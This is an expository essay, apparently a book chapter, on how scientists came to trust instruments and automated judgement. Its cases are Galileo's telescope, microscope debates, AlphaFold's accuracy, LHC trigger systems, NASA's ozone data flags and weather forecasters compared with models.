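Galileo's best reply to the charge that Jupiter's moons were an illusion was the way they moved. On 7 January 1610 he saw three small stars in a line with Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west, and took them for fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west. On the 10th he could find only two, both to the east. By the 11th he had concluded that they were travelling with Jupiter, and on the 13th, after fixing his telescope more firmly, he counted four. *Sidereus Nuncius* (*The Starry Messenger*), published that March, recorded more than sixty arrangements of the moons over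 44 almost consecutive nights. Biagioli compares this evidence to a film rather than a snapshot. A flaw in the glass might put a spot of light beside a bright planet, but it is hard to see how it could produce four spots that moved back and forth along a line, each at its own pace, while following Jupiter across the sky.

Other observers then saw the moons through other telescopes. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, saw them in May 1610 through a telescope he had built. Kepler saw them around the end of August, using a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne. Observers in England and France followed in October and November. In Rome, Christoph Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Jesuit college, had reportedly said that if Galileo saw four new planets around Jupiter, he must have put them in the telescope first.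 By late November, Clavius and his colleagues had seen them too, using telescopes made by Santini and by one of Clavius's students.

Galileo did little to help other astronomers confirm his findings. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, but Kepler and Magini received nothing when they asked him for a telescope or a lens. Biagioli thinks Galileo was less afraid that astronomers would disbelieve him than that they would confirm his findings and then make the next discovery before he did. Because of this secrecy, most of the confirmations came from telescopes that Galileo had neither made nor controlled, which made them better evidence than a tour with his own instrument would have been.

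In April 1611 Cardinal Bellarmine asked the four Jesuit mathematicians for a formal report, and all four signed a statement confirming the discoveries, as the Vatican Observatory recounts. They had been slow to commit themselves partly because the telescope was unproven and partly, according to *I Am Now the Starry Messenger*, because their order had strict rules for preserving unity. Clavius accepted that the Moon looked uneven through a telescope, but he thought differences in density were a more likely explanation than an uneven surface. Observers using other telescopes had confirmed what could be seen, but they still had to work out what it meant.

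Telescopes of similar quality could also mislead everyone in the same way. In the summer of 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as three bodies, a large one between two smaller ones. The smaller bodies never moved, so he stopped watching the planet, and when he looked again in 1612 they had vanished. He had been seeing Saturn's ring, which almost disappears when it is edge-on to the Earth, but his lenses could not show it clearly. A similar telescope would have shown much the same thing. Astronomers needed better telescopes and nearly fifty years to identify the ring.

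All this happened before anyone had published a satisfactory explanation of how a telescope works. Galileo promised a book on the subject but never published one, and Kepler's theory of telescope lenses came out only in 1611, after the Jesuits had seen the moons.

### Hacking's two arguments about microscopes

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats telescopes and microscopes differently. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he counts Jupiter's moons as observable because an astronaut could travel there and see them. A virus is unobservable by this standard because nobody can get close enough to see it with the naked eye. Van Fraassen holds that science aims to give a true account of observable things, and that a scientist may accept and use a theory without believing its claims about unobservable ones. A biologist could therefore rely on a microscope every day and remain undecided about whether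 its images show anything real.

Ian Hacking, another philosopher of science, replied in a 1981 essay, *Do We See Through a Microscope?* One of his examples was dense bodies, small dots that appear in electron microscope images of blood platelets. An electron microscope forms an image from electrons that pass through a thin specimen, while a fluorescence microscope uses the light that certain substances in the specimen give off after absorbing light of another colour. Biologists mounted a specimen on a metal grid with lettered squares so they could find the same place with both microscopes. Both showed the dots in the same arrangement in the same square. Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes had produced identical patterns of artefacts.

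The argument gives good reason to think that the dots are in the specimen, but it does not show what they are. Hacking regarded this as a strength, because a biologist can be confident that something is there without having any theory about it. But the two processes have to be independent from the start, including in how the specimen is prepared. From the 1950s onwards, for example, bacteriologists in many laboratories saw folded membranes, which they named mesosomes, in electron microscope images. The laboratories had good microscopes, but they preserved the cells with similar chemicals. Bacteriologists later attributed the mesosomes to those chemicals, since they generally did not find them in bacteria that they had frozen quickly instead.

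Hacking's other argument relies on how the grid is made. Someone draws its lines and letters in ink at a readable size, a photographic process shrinks the drawing until nobody can read it, and a technician deposits metal along the lines. The microscope then shows the same lines and letters, so it has been tested against a known pattern at a scale too small for the eye to see. For the image to be unreliable, the shrinking process would have to go wrong at some invisible scale, and the microscope would have to introduce exactly the opposite error. Hacking found this incredible, especially because several kinds of microscope show the same grid. Still, a sharp metal grid is much easier to image than a stained slice of a cell, so the test leaves open how well the microscope handles the specimens biologists care about.

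Van Fraassen objected that saying the tiny grid has the shape of the drawing already assumes that we know what the shrinking process did once the grid was too small to see. He also answered the argument from coincidence. Scientists design their instruments and procedures to keep the features that persist from one image to the next and discard the others as artefacts, so it is not very surprising that the remaining features agree.

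He claimed only that the evidence does not oblige anyone to believe in what the images seem to show, not that the images were wrong. Hacking seems to have the better case about the grid, because the alternative requires two errors that cancel each other perfectly. The point about selection is harder to dismiss, and it applies to any instrument whose makers adjusted it until it produced the results they expected.

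### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, was adjusted in this way on a very large scale. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and each link in the chain is called a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and predicts the positions of the atoms in each residue.

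DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a neural network, on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein shapes that scientists have worked out by experiment. No one gave it a formula for predicting a shape from a sequence. AlphaFold also compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

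Each residue comes with a confidence score between 0 and 100. The score, called pLDDT, is an estimate of how well the prediction would do on a test known as the local distance difference test. For each residue, the test takes the distances to its neighbours in the predicted structure and compares them with the distances in the real one. It finds the percentage that agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a hydrogen atom.)

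Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and 12 of the distances agree to within 0.5 Å, 17 to within 1 Å, 19 to within 2 Å and all 20 to within 4 Å. The percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, and the residue's score is their average, 85.

Nobody knows the real distances for a new protein, so the network estimates the score from what it learned in training. The confidence score is therefore a second prediction, and people have to test it as they test the first. A score of 90 does not mean the residue has a 90 per cent chance of being in the right place. The score is also mostly local. If a protein has two compact parts and AlphaFold folds both correctly but joins them at the wrong angle, the residues in both parts can still score highly.

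The main public test of such systems is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Competitors cannot see those results, so they cannot adjust their systems to match them, which deals with most of van Fraassen's worry about selection. After the 2020 contest, the assessors described the accuracy of AlphaFold's second version as competitive with the best experiments. DeepMind also tested the system's confidence score and found that it was as likely to be too low as too high, and that its correlation with the true score was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect.

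### Comparing predictions with experimental maps

Most tests of AlphaFold compare its predictions with models in the Protein Data Bank, but those models are themselves interpretations. In X-ray crystallography, scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein, use the scattered rays to calculate a map of where the electrons are, and then fit atoms into the map. They may fit the atoms badly where the map is faint, so some scientists suggested that AlphaFold might be right in places where it disagreed with those models.

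In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this on proteins that entered the archive between December 2021 and May 2022. They recalculated the maps from the original X-ray data without using the archived models, and kept the 102 best maps. Their method started from AlphaFold's predictions, so any leftover bias in the maps should have favoured AlphaFold.

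The archived models nevertheless fitted the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for the predictions. Some predictions had the right details but were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong position. Digitally bending each prediction towards the archived model raised the average correlation to 0.67, which still left most of the gap.

A protein is flexible, and its shape depends partly on how its molecules pack in the crystal. To find out how much disagreement was normal, the researchers also compared 926 pairs of experimental structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal. The table shows the position errors for the central carbon atom of each residue, with those pairs in the last row.

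| Confidence score | Median error (Å) | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystals | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score is informative, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But even in the top band, one residue in ten was more than 2 Å out of place. In one protein, a stretch of residues that all scored above 90 hardly matched the experimental map.

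The researchers looked separately at side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and often do the protein's chemical work. In the parts that AlphaFold predicted with moderate or high confidence, 20 per cent of side chains were arranged differently from those in the archived model, and 7 per cent were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data. For the pairs of crystals, the figures were 6 and 2 per cent. AlphaFold did no better on the 733 residues that biologists had thought worth mentioning by name in the original publications. Of these, 53, also 7 per cent, conflicted with the data.

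How much an error of 1 Å matters depends on the purpose. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins can ignore it, because differences of 2 or 3 Å are expected anyway, but it could mislead a chemist trying to fit a drug into a pocket on the protein's surface. The mistakes are also hard to spot by eye. By the usual measures, the predictions were slightly more chemically plausible than the archived models, with unusual side-chain shapes in 0.2 per cent of cases compared with 1.5 per cent. Observers using Galileo's telescope could at least see blurs and coloured fringes, which gave them a reason to be careful.

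Some errors have a known cause. The version tested here did not account for metal ions, drugs, chemical modifications or the protein's surroundings, and it had only a limited ability to handle proteins that can take several shapes. In one case, two copies of a protein exchange sections and lock together, but AlphaFold predicted a single compact chain. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, can include DNA, ions and many small molecules, so these results do not measure the newer version's accuracy on such combinations.

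The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since they make their living from experimental structures. Terwilliger told colleagues that the article would help them "make the case that the experiment is still very much needed". But their figures broadly match DeepMind's own estimates of side-chain errors. If anything, the sample favoured AlphaFold, since 86 per cent of its residues scored above 90, compared with only 36 per cent across all human proteins. Many of the low-scoring stretches in human proteins probably have no fixed shape for an experiment to find either.

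### How structural biologists divide the work

Structural biologists have mostly used AlphaFold's predictions as a starting point for experiments. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, which is how far along its cycle the wave is when it arrives. Researchers need the phases to calculate a map of the protein's electrons. The usual solution, molecular replacement, borrows approximate phases from a similar protein whose structure is known, and it fails if no such protein is available. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that researchers have used predictions to solve structures for which every model from the Protein Data Bank had failed, including proteins with shapes that nobody had seen before.

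The two main software packages for crystallography convert AlphaFold's confidence score into the number that crystallographers already use to describe how blurred an atom's position is, so that doubtful regions count for less. Users can also trim the prediction and split it into compact parts before placing it in the crystal. Afterwards they run checks and repair the problem areas by hand, as *An outlook on structural biology after AlphaFold* explains. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a tool that automates much of this cycle by alternating between predicting a structure and rebuilding it to fit the X-ray data, until it has both a map and a model.

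This was still the recommended practice at the end of 2025. In *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination*, a workshop talk given in Taipei that December, Terwilliger (2025) taught crystallographers that predictions are "great hypotheses" that can turn out to be awesome, distorted or wrong, and he used the same table of errors as in 2023. His slides are good evidence of what the people who write the software advise, but not of how many laboratories follow the advice or how often biologists now skip the experiment. Read, Baker and colleagues (2023), who are experimentalists too, had also argued in *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* that experiments would remain necessary.

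In this arrangement, the crystallographer delegates a task to AlphaFold, which predicts a shape that the X-ray data can contradict. The check is less independent than it was when crystallographers worked without predictions, because phases taken from the predicted model bias the electron density map towards that model. To guard against this, crystallographers leave out a small part of the data when adjusting the model, then test how well the finished model predicts it.

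Most of AlphaFold's 200 million predictions will never be checked against X-ray data. If a drug company uses a program to discard every protein whose predicted shape lacks a suitable pocket, and its chemists examine only the rest, the company has delegated a decision, as in the search for exploding stars. If AlphaFold wrongly predicts that a protein's pocket is closed, the program will discard that protein and nobody will look at it again.

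### An instrument that learned from examples

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, argues that learning changes what a measuring instrument is. The designer of a traditional instrument relies on a fixed physical relation. Mercury expands by a known amount for each degree, and a thermometer's scale follows from that. In a learned instrument, the relation between input and output comes from training, so the choice of examples and the way the developers scored errors become part of the measuring procedure. Two systems that claim to measure the same quantity can therefore measure it differently. (AlphaFold receives no signal from the protein itself, which is one reason to doubt that "instrument" is the right word at all.)

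Žliobaitė thinks the usual safeguards are still essential but no longer sufficient. Calibration shows how a learned instrument performs on data like the test data, but may reveal little about how it performs on other data. A replication may fail only because the second laboratory used a version that was trained differently. Peer reviewers can read the reported accuracy but often cannot see the assumptions behind it. Responsibility is also harder to trace. In a large collaboration like the charm experiment that Hardwig described, each part of the result has some member who can in principle defend it, but no one at DeepMind can defend in the same way where AlphaFold put a particular side chain.

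The early history of the telescope counts against a strong version of this argument, since astronomers accepted Jupiter's moons before they had a good theory of the instrument. People can evidently learn to trust a device by testing it. A theory adds knowledge of where the device will fail. Optics explains why a simple lens produces coloured fringes, and it lets an astronomer calculate in advance whether a telescope of a given size could show Saturn's ring. It also answers Horky, because a lens bends light from a ship and from Jupiter by the same law. No such law guarantees that a network which does well on familiar proteins will do well on unfamiliar ones, so Horky's objection is reasonable for a learned instrument, even though he was wrong about the telescope.

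AlphaFold's record suggests that testing can still justify considerable trust. Its confidence score was reliable on proteins outside its training data, and biologists have a fair idea of what the system leaves out. But the maps used to test its predictions came from proteins that form good crystals, and Terwilliger and colleagues acknowledge that they had few low-confidence residues to test. For proteins unlike these, a researcher has to rely on the score, which comes from the same network as the prediction.

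Scientists who insisted on a physical theory would often get less accurate results. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 published comparisons between AI and older methods of analysis. In the comparisons from 2020 to 2024 with scientific computing, such as physical simulation, AI was both more accurate and cheaper in 49.5 per cent of cases, and cheaper but less accurate in another 34.8 per cent. Published comparisons probably overstate the newer method's advantage, since researchers have little reason to write up a new system that lost. Even allowing generously for this, many scientists have good reason to choose an AI model.

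Žliobaitė's most practical warning is that scientists may treat the confidence scores from these instruments as verdicts, as many have treated the threshold for statistical significance. A single score can obscure very different kinds of uncertainty. A low AlphaFold score may mean that the network had too little evidence, or that this part of the protein has no fixed shape. A high score for a pocket in a protein may be justified by the sequence and still mislead a chemist if, in a living cell, the pocket holds a zinc ion that the prediction omitted.

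## Particle detectors and ozone satellites: machines that decide which data to keep

A crystallographer who doubts an AlphaFold prediction can test it with an experiment on the protein. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, cannot go back and check most of the collisions they produce, because electronics discard nearly all the data within a few millionths of a second. Physicists write the rules for what to keep, but they delegate the individual decisions to machines, and nobody reviews those decisions before they take effect. The LHC's experiments have worked this way since their first run, a decade before large language models came into general use.

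### From 40 million crossings to a few thousand records

The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them cross inside its detectors. Separate collaborations of physicists run the two largest general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. In *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) explains that the ring has 3,564 slots for bunches of protons and that each bunch goes around 11,245 times a second. That allows about 40 million crossings a second, but some slots stay empty, so the real number is nearer 30 million.

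Physicists call the record of one crossing an event. A full ATLAS event takes up about 1.5 megabytes (Toffolin, 2026, *The ATLAS Trigger System*), so storing every event would mean writing about 45 terabytes a second. Both experiments instead use a trigger, which selects events in two stages.

Custom-built electronics make the first selection. In CMS they have about 4 microseconds to decide, using only coarse information from the calorimeters, which measure the energy of particles, and from the detectors for muons, heavier relatives of the electron. They don't use the tracks that particles leave in the inner part of the detector. In the latest run this stage passed on up to 110,000 events a second, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). The limit comes from the electronics that read out the detector, so buying more computers would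 not raise it much.

Software then examines the surviving events in full detail. ATLAS runs it on around 60,000 processor cores and typically takes 300 milliseconds per event, while a buffer holds the data. Its main physics stream keeps about 3,000 events a second, or roughly one crossing in 10,000, and CMS keeps a few thousand. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, stresses that an event rejected at this point "can never be recovered". Running the accelerator for longer produces more collisions of a common kind, but it doesn't help if physicists don't know they have missed a rare kind.

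The LHC's last beams before a long upgrade circulated on 27 June 2026, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026). CERN plans to start the improved machine in 2030, with 140 to 200 proton collisions in each crossing instead of about 60. Both experiments will replace their triggers completely.

### The menu

The software stage follows a list of rules called a menu. Each rule is a fixed sequence of calculations and tests, and the software keeps any event that passes at least one sequence. *Performance of the CMS high-level trigger during LHC Run 2* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes menus of around 600 rules, with about a dozen new menus a year between 2016 and 2018. The table gives five of the 2018 rules, with thresholds in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), the unit particle physicists use for energy and, loosely, for momentum.

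| What the event must contain | Hardware threshold | Software threshold | Events kept per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One muon | 22 | 50 | 49 |
| One muon with little else near it | 22 | 24 | 230 |
| One photon | 30 | 200 | 16 |
| One jet (a narrow spray of particles) | 180 | 500 | 16 |
| Missing momentum, a sign that something escaped unseen | 100 | 120 | 49 |

A 30 GeV muon passes if it is isolated, but one inside a jet is rejected unless the event satisfies another rule. The thresholds reflect judgements about what is worth storing. The full menu of rules kept about 1,600 events a second near peak beam intensity, so lowering the threshold for one group's muons would leave less room for another group's jets. CMS gave roughly a third of these events to searches for new particles and a third to measurements, including those of the Higgs boson. The rest went to particles containing bottom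 quarks and to checks on the detector.

CMS publishes the main thresholds and rates, so an outside physicist can work out which events the experiment would have missed and argue for a different rule. To affect which events are kept, the physicist has to make that argument before the collisions happen.

### Finding out what the rules miss

To check a strict rule, physicists also run looser ones and store only a fraction of the events that pass. For example, the strict rule might require a jet above 500 GeV, while a looser rule accepts jets above 300 GeV but stores only one such event in a thousand. Physicists can later remeasure the stored jets with slower, more accurate software. If 1,000 of them turn out to be above 500 GeV and the strict rule would have accepted 970 of those, its efficiency is 97 per cent, and physicists can correct their results for the missing 3 per cent.

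The experiments also keep "zero-bias" data, which *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes as the output of a random trigger with no preference for any kind of physics. A random sample can expose mistakes about common events but is almost useless for rare ones. If a new particle appeared once a day and the sample contained one crossing in a million, physicists would wait about 2,700 years, on average, for one example. They therefore test the rules for rare particles on simulated events, which requires some prior idea of how those particles behave.

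A whole menu can also miss a kind of particle that nobody meant to exclude. In *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program*, the CMS Collaboration (2026) explains that the standard rules generally assume that new particles decay at once, where the protons collide. Looking for tracks that start elsewhere takes much more computing, so a particle that travels some distance before decaying could fail every standard test. For the run that began in 2022, CMS added and improved rules for such cases, including jets that arrive late and muons that start away from the beam, and measured the efficiency of each. These changes could not recover collisions that earlier menus had discarded.

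Sometimes a partial record is enough. In 2011 the beams became more intense and CMS had to raise its thresholds for jets, so it could no longer search for lighter particles that decay into two jets. In the last weeks of that year's run, it tried a method called data scouting, which kept the low thresholds but stored little more than the energy and direction of each jet. This made each record about a hundred times smaller than usual. The use of data scouting has since grown, and the physicist Matt Strassler notes that CMS now keeps sketchy information about a significant fraction of the events that the software stage rejects. However, nobody can reconstruct those events later with better software, because the raw data are gone.

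### Triggers that learn what is unusual

All these rules require someone to specify what to look for. In 2024 CMS began selecting events with two neural networks that do not target any particular particle. The better documented one, AXOL1TL, runs in the hardware stage. It receives a short description of each event: the momentum and direction of up to ten jets, four muons and four electrons or photons, plus the missing momentum.

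AXOL1TL is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then rebuild the input from them. Physicists trained it on zero-bias data, which consist almost entirely of ordinary collisions. The training also pushes the compressed numbers towards zero, so familiar kinds of event end up near zero and unfamiliar ones tend to land further away. In the version that *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) describes, the trigger runs only the compressing half of the network, which gives eight numbers, μ₁ to μ₈. The anomaly score is the sum of their squares:

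score = μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

An event passes if its score is above a threshold. Physicists set the threshold according to how many events they have the capacity to accept. CICADA, the other network, takes as input a map of energy in the calorimeters before any software or circuit has identified jets or electrons in it.

During 2024 the two networks selected more than four billion events. A preliminary note by the CMS Collaboration (2026), *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment*, reports that almost 740 million of these would otherwise have been lost, because no other hardware rule accepted them. As a check, physicists looked at pairs of muons in the events AXOL1TL chose. Two known particles, the J/ψ and the Z boson, stood out clearly, and the rarer Z boson was enhanced more strongly. The network had evidently learned something about physics, not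 only about detector noise. Nobody has yet searched the new events for unknown particles.

In a conventional rule, a physicist specifies what is interesting, such as an isolated muon above 24 GeV. For AXOL1TL, physicists choose the training data, the inputs, the design of the network and the number of events to accept, but they do not write down what counts as unusual. The network is a fixed rule in the sense that the same input always produces the same score, but nobody can read and dispute it line by line.

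The physicists' choices also affect the result in ways they did not intend. According to the CMS note, the networks favour events with many particles, high energy or a lot of missing momentum, which the ordinary rules usually keep anyway. The meaning of "unusual" can also change between versions. Giacalone (2026), in *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*, reports that the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, scores events by how badly the network rebuilds its input instead of by the size of the compressed numbers. It was more efficient than the fourth version for most, but not all, of the simulated particles in the comparison.

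CMS has run into the same ambiguity in data it had already stored. Vami describes a search of collisions from 2016 to 2018 in which five learned methods each picked out the most anomalous 1 per cent of events with two jets. None found a significant excess. Their largest fluctuations appeared at different masses, some at 2.3 teraelectronvolts (TeV) and others at 4.7 or 4.9, and two methods showed almost nothing. In a separate test, one of the techniques did rediscover the top quark without labels marking which events contained one. A search designed for a specific particle was still more sensitive to that particle than any general method.

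CMS limited the risk by adding the networks to 141 purpose-built hardware rules without removing any. Events selected only by the networks took up less than 1 per cent of the hardware stage's capacity. If the networks select uninteresting events, CMS wastes a little capacity but still keeps everything the ordinary rules select. CMS has to monitor the networks and retrain them periodically, because their scores drift when the beams or the detector change. ATLAS has been more cautious with its own anomaly trigger, GELATO. Giacalone reports that GELATO's software stage keeps one event every ten seconds, compared with a target of ten a second.

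### The ozone readings that NASA flagged

A particle detector's trigger deletes the data it rejects. Many people believe that NASA's software also deleted the first satellite evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole.

In May 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, of the British Antarctic Survey, reported in *Nature* that spring ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay, measured with ground instruments, had fallen dramatically. In October 1983 the level dropped for the first time below 200 Dobson units, enough ozone to form a layer 2 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over all of Antarctica since late 1978, but NASA had published nothing about a loss.

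The Lawrence Hall of Science's teaching text *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85* gives the popular explanation that scientists had told the computer to "ignore" readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to the full record. In *What did NASA know?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) admits that he had often told this story before he looked into it.

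The software did flag any ozone total below 180 Dobson units as suspect. The satellite measured ultraviolet light coming back from the atmosphere, and the software estimated how much ozone would produce that reading. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who both worked on the data at NASA, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software did this using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height. The profiles covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units, and the software could not reliably interpret readings far outside that range. The limit therefore reflected what the calibration covered, and not just an assumption about how much ozone there ought to be.

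McPeters had already objected to the popular story in a letter that the mathematician Friedrich Pukelsheim printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990). He wrote that the software marked data as "not being of best quality" but never threw them out. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be wrong because of transmission errors and other faults. He traced the myth to a NASA colleague who had not worked directly on the processing and gave a mistaken answer on the television programme *NOVA*.

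The NASA scientists attribute the delay to more ordinary causes. On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre in Virginia to ask whether satellites could confirm the low values at Halley Bay. Staff there forwarded the letter to a colleague, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it reached the satellite team in Maryland. The team could not have answered yet anyway, because processing was running about nine months late. When it processed the October data in June or July 1984, it noticed a sudden jump in the number of flags.

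The scientists first suspected a fault in the satellite, which was well past its intended life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared its readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 Dobson units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its observations had used the wrong wavelengths. New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman and his colleagues published first.

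These are the recollections of people with a reputation to defend, as McPeters knew. But the conference summary supports them, since its title includes the phrase "anomalously small ozone densities" and the team submitted it five months before the *Nature* paper appeared. Farman gave a less kind account in an oral history, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He said that the software had flagged about 70 per cent of that October's data and that nobody was looking, though he conceded that "at least they didn't delete it". His claim that nobody was looking is hard to reconcile with the summary.

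An earlier incident gives his complaint some support. In 1978 Thomas Kleespies, a young programmer on NASA's ozone team, plotted where the software had failed on data from an older satellite. The failures, which included readings below a limit of about 200 units, were mostly over Antarctica. As he recalls in *Discovering the ozone hole* (2015), the senior scientists discussed his plots for most of an hour without resolving the matter. Kleespies likes to say that he had found an early sign of the ozone hole, but this is doubtful because his data came from 1970 and 1971, and NOAA, the US agency for the atmosphere and oceans, dates the recurring large-scale loss in the satellite record to the early 1980s. The incident does show that flagging data is of little use until someone has the time and knowledge to investigate.

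### The terms on which scientists delegated

The NASA team could correct its mistake because the rule was explicit and the data still existed. When the scientists realised that the standard profiles stopped at 200 units, they extended the profiles to lower values and reprocessed the same readings. The resulting map of 1 October 1983 had some wrong values, but its overall pattern closely resembles later versions made with better profiles. If the software had deleted the readings, as a trigger does, the team could not have made that map even with a better method.

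Checking against a second instrument was less straightforward. Readings from the South Pole station misled the team for months, because a disagreement between two instruments does not show which one is wrong. Halley Bay's measurements were correct all along, but they did not go to the archive that NASA used. Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups more than excessive faith in algorithms, and the dates largely support him. At the LHC, ATLAS and CMS can check each other's discoveries, as they did with the Higgs boson in 2012. Neither can recover what the other has discarded, because each records only its own collisions, and an assumption built into both trigger menus could make both miss the same particle.

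Both systems also had a narrow job. The trigger could only keep or drop an event, and the satellite software could only accept or flag a reading. Because there were so few options, physicists could sample the rejected events and NASA could count its flags. Scientists still chose the questions and decided what the results meant. An AI agent that chooses what to study has far more options, and there is no obvious way to randomly sample the questions it passed over.

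## Weather forecasting: human judgement measured against models

Weather can be observed whether or not a forecaster predicted it, unlike a collision that a trigger discarded, so a forecast of rain for tomorrow can be checked by tomorrow night. The US National Weather Service has therefore been able to compare its forecasters with automatic forecasts for the same places and hours since at least the 1970s. *AFOS-Era Verification of Guidance and Local Aviation/Public Weather Forecasts* (Carter, Dagostaro and colleagues, 1985) is one of a regular series of these comparisons. No other science has such a long daily record of human judgement against a machine's. Meteorologists can use this record to tell when human judgement has become redundant, meaning that adding it to the machine's forecast no longer improves the result.

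### From hand-drawn charts to equations

Before computers, forecasters plotted reports of pressure, wind and temperature on a map, drew the weather systems by hand and judged from experience where the systems would move. In 1950 the American meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues used ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate forecasts one day ahead from simplified equations of air flow. Each forecast took about a day. The United States began producing numerical forecasts routinely in 1955.

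A numerical model divides the atmosphere into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how those values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the time of the forecast. A small part of the calculation is easy to do by hand. If the temperature rises by 1 °C every 100 kilometres upwind of a place, and the wind blows at 10 metres a second, air from 36 kilometres away arrives each hour and warms the place by about 0.36 °C. A real model also has to account for sunshine, evaporation, mountains and much else, in millions of boxes at once.

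Every box needs a starting value, including boxes over oceans, where hardly anyone takes measurements. Meteorologists fill the gaps by data assimilation: they correct the model's previous forecast for the present hour with the observations that have come in since. The result is called an analysis.

The boxes are too large to show a frosty valley or a windy ridge, so forecasters also use a statistical correction known as model output statistics, or MOS. According to Mount Washington Observatory's *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024), two Weather Service meteorologists introduced the term in 1972. They compared what a model had predicted in the past with what a weather station then recorded, and looked for a formula connecting the two. For an imaginary valley station, the formula might be:

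night minimum = model's minimum − 3 + 0.5 × model's wind speed

The formula lowers the model's forecast minimum from 6 °C to 3 °C on a calm night, when cold air collects in the valley, but leaves it at 6 °C when the wind is 6 metres a second. It corrects recurring errors but does badly in weather so unusual that the station's records contain few examples of it.

Forecasters look at the latest satellite and radar images, compare several models, discount any that seems wrong, and decide whether the statistical correction suits the day's weather. For the first few hours of a forecast they rely mainly on observations, and after that increasingly on the models.

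### Snellman's warning

Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services for the Weather Service's Western Region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a "meteorological cancer" was spreading through forecast offices. Forecasters could now come to work, accept the computer's forecast and the MOS corrections, put them into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He wrote that many were doing so and were becoming communicators more than meteorologists.

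Snellman blamed the forecasters' managers more than the computers. Forecasters who departed from the automatic guidance were usually criticised if they were wrong but seldom praised if they were right. Some senior officials wanted forecasters to handle only the first few hours and leave the rest to the machine. Snellman thought this plan would fail in critical situations, because forecasters used to accepting the guidance would be like athletes expected to win big games without ever practising. He also quoted a letter from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist, who regretted that daily discussions of the weather map had stopped. Young forecasters still learned the theory, but Sawyer wondered if they gained the same insight into how the atmosphere works.

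Snellman, who was not nostalgic about the old methods, recalled that "wise old forecasters" in the 1950s had wrongly said numerical prediction would never produce a decent forecast. National forecasts improved greatly after 1958, when the computer's results began to arrive in time for forecasters to use them.

His evidence that the cancer had already taken hold was thin. Forecasts for Chicago had become slightly worse over six years and then better for two, and he admitted that he did not know enough to be confident of the cause. (Chicago's forecasts had also improved after 1951, the year he left the office there, so someone could argue that his departure was responsible.)

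The Western Region's own experiment was more informative. From December 1975 it scored each office's forecasts of the chance of rain against MOS, ranked the offices by how much they had improved on it, and sent out the results every week. That winter the forecasters produced the best rain forecasts the region had ever issued, and their lead over MOS, which had been shrinking, grew again. Snellman compared that winter only with earlier ones, so the contest may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that forecasters had nothing left to add.

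The region also compared forecasts for 16 airports between March and September 1976. Forecasters correctly predicted 28 per cent of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, and MOS only 11 per cent. The two sets of forecasts scored about equally well under the Weather Service's official procedure, which Snellman thought missed the differences that mattered in practice. But his percentages don't show how often forecasters warned of low cloud that never came.

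### How to calculate a skill score

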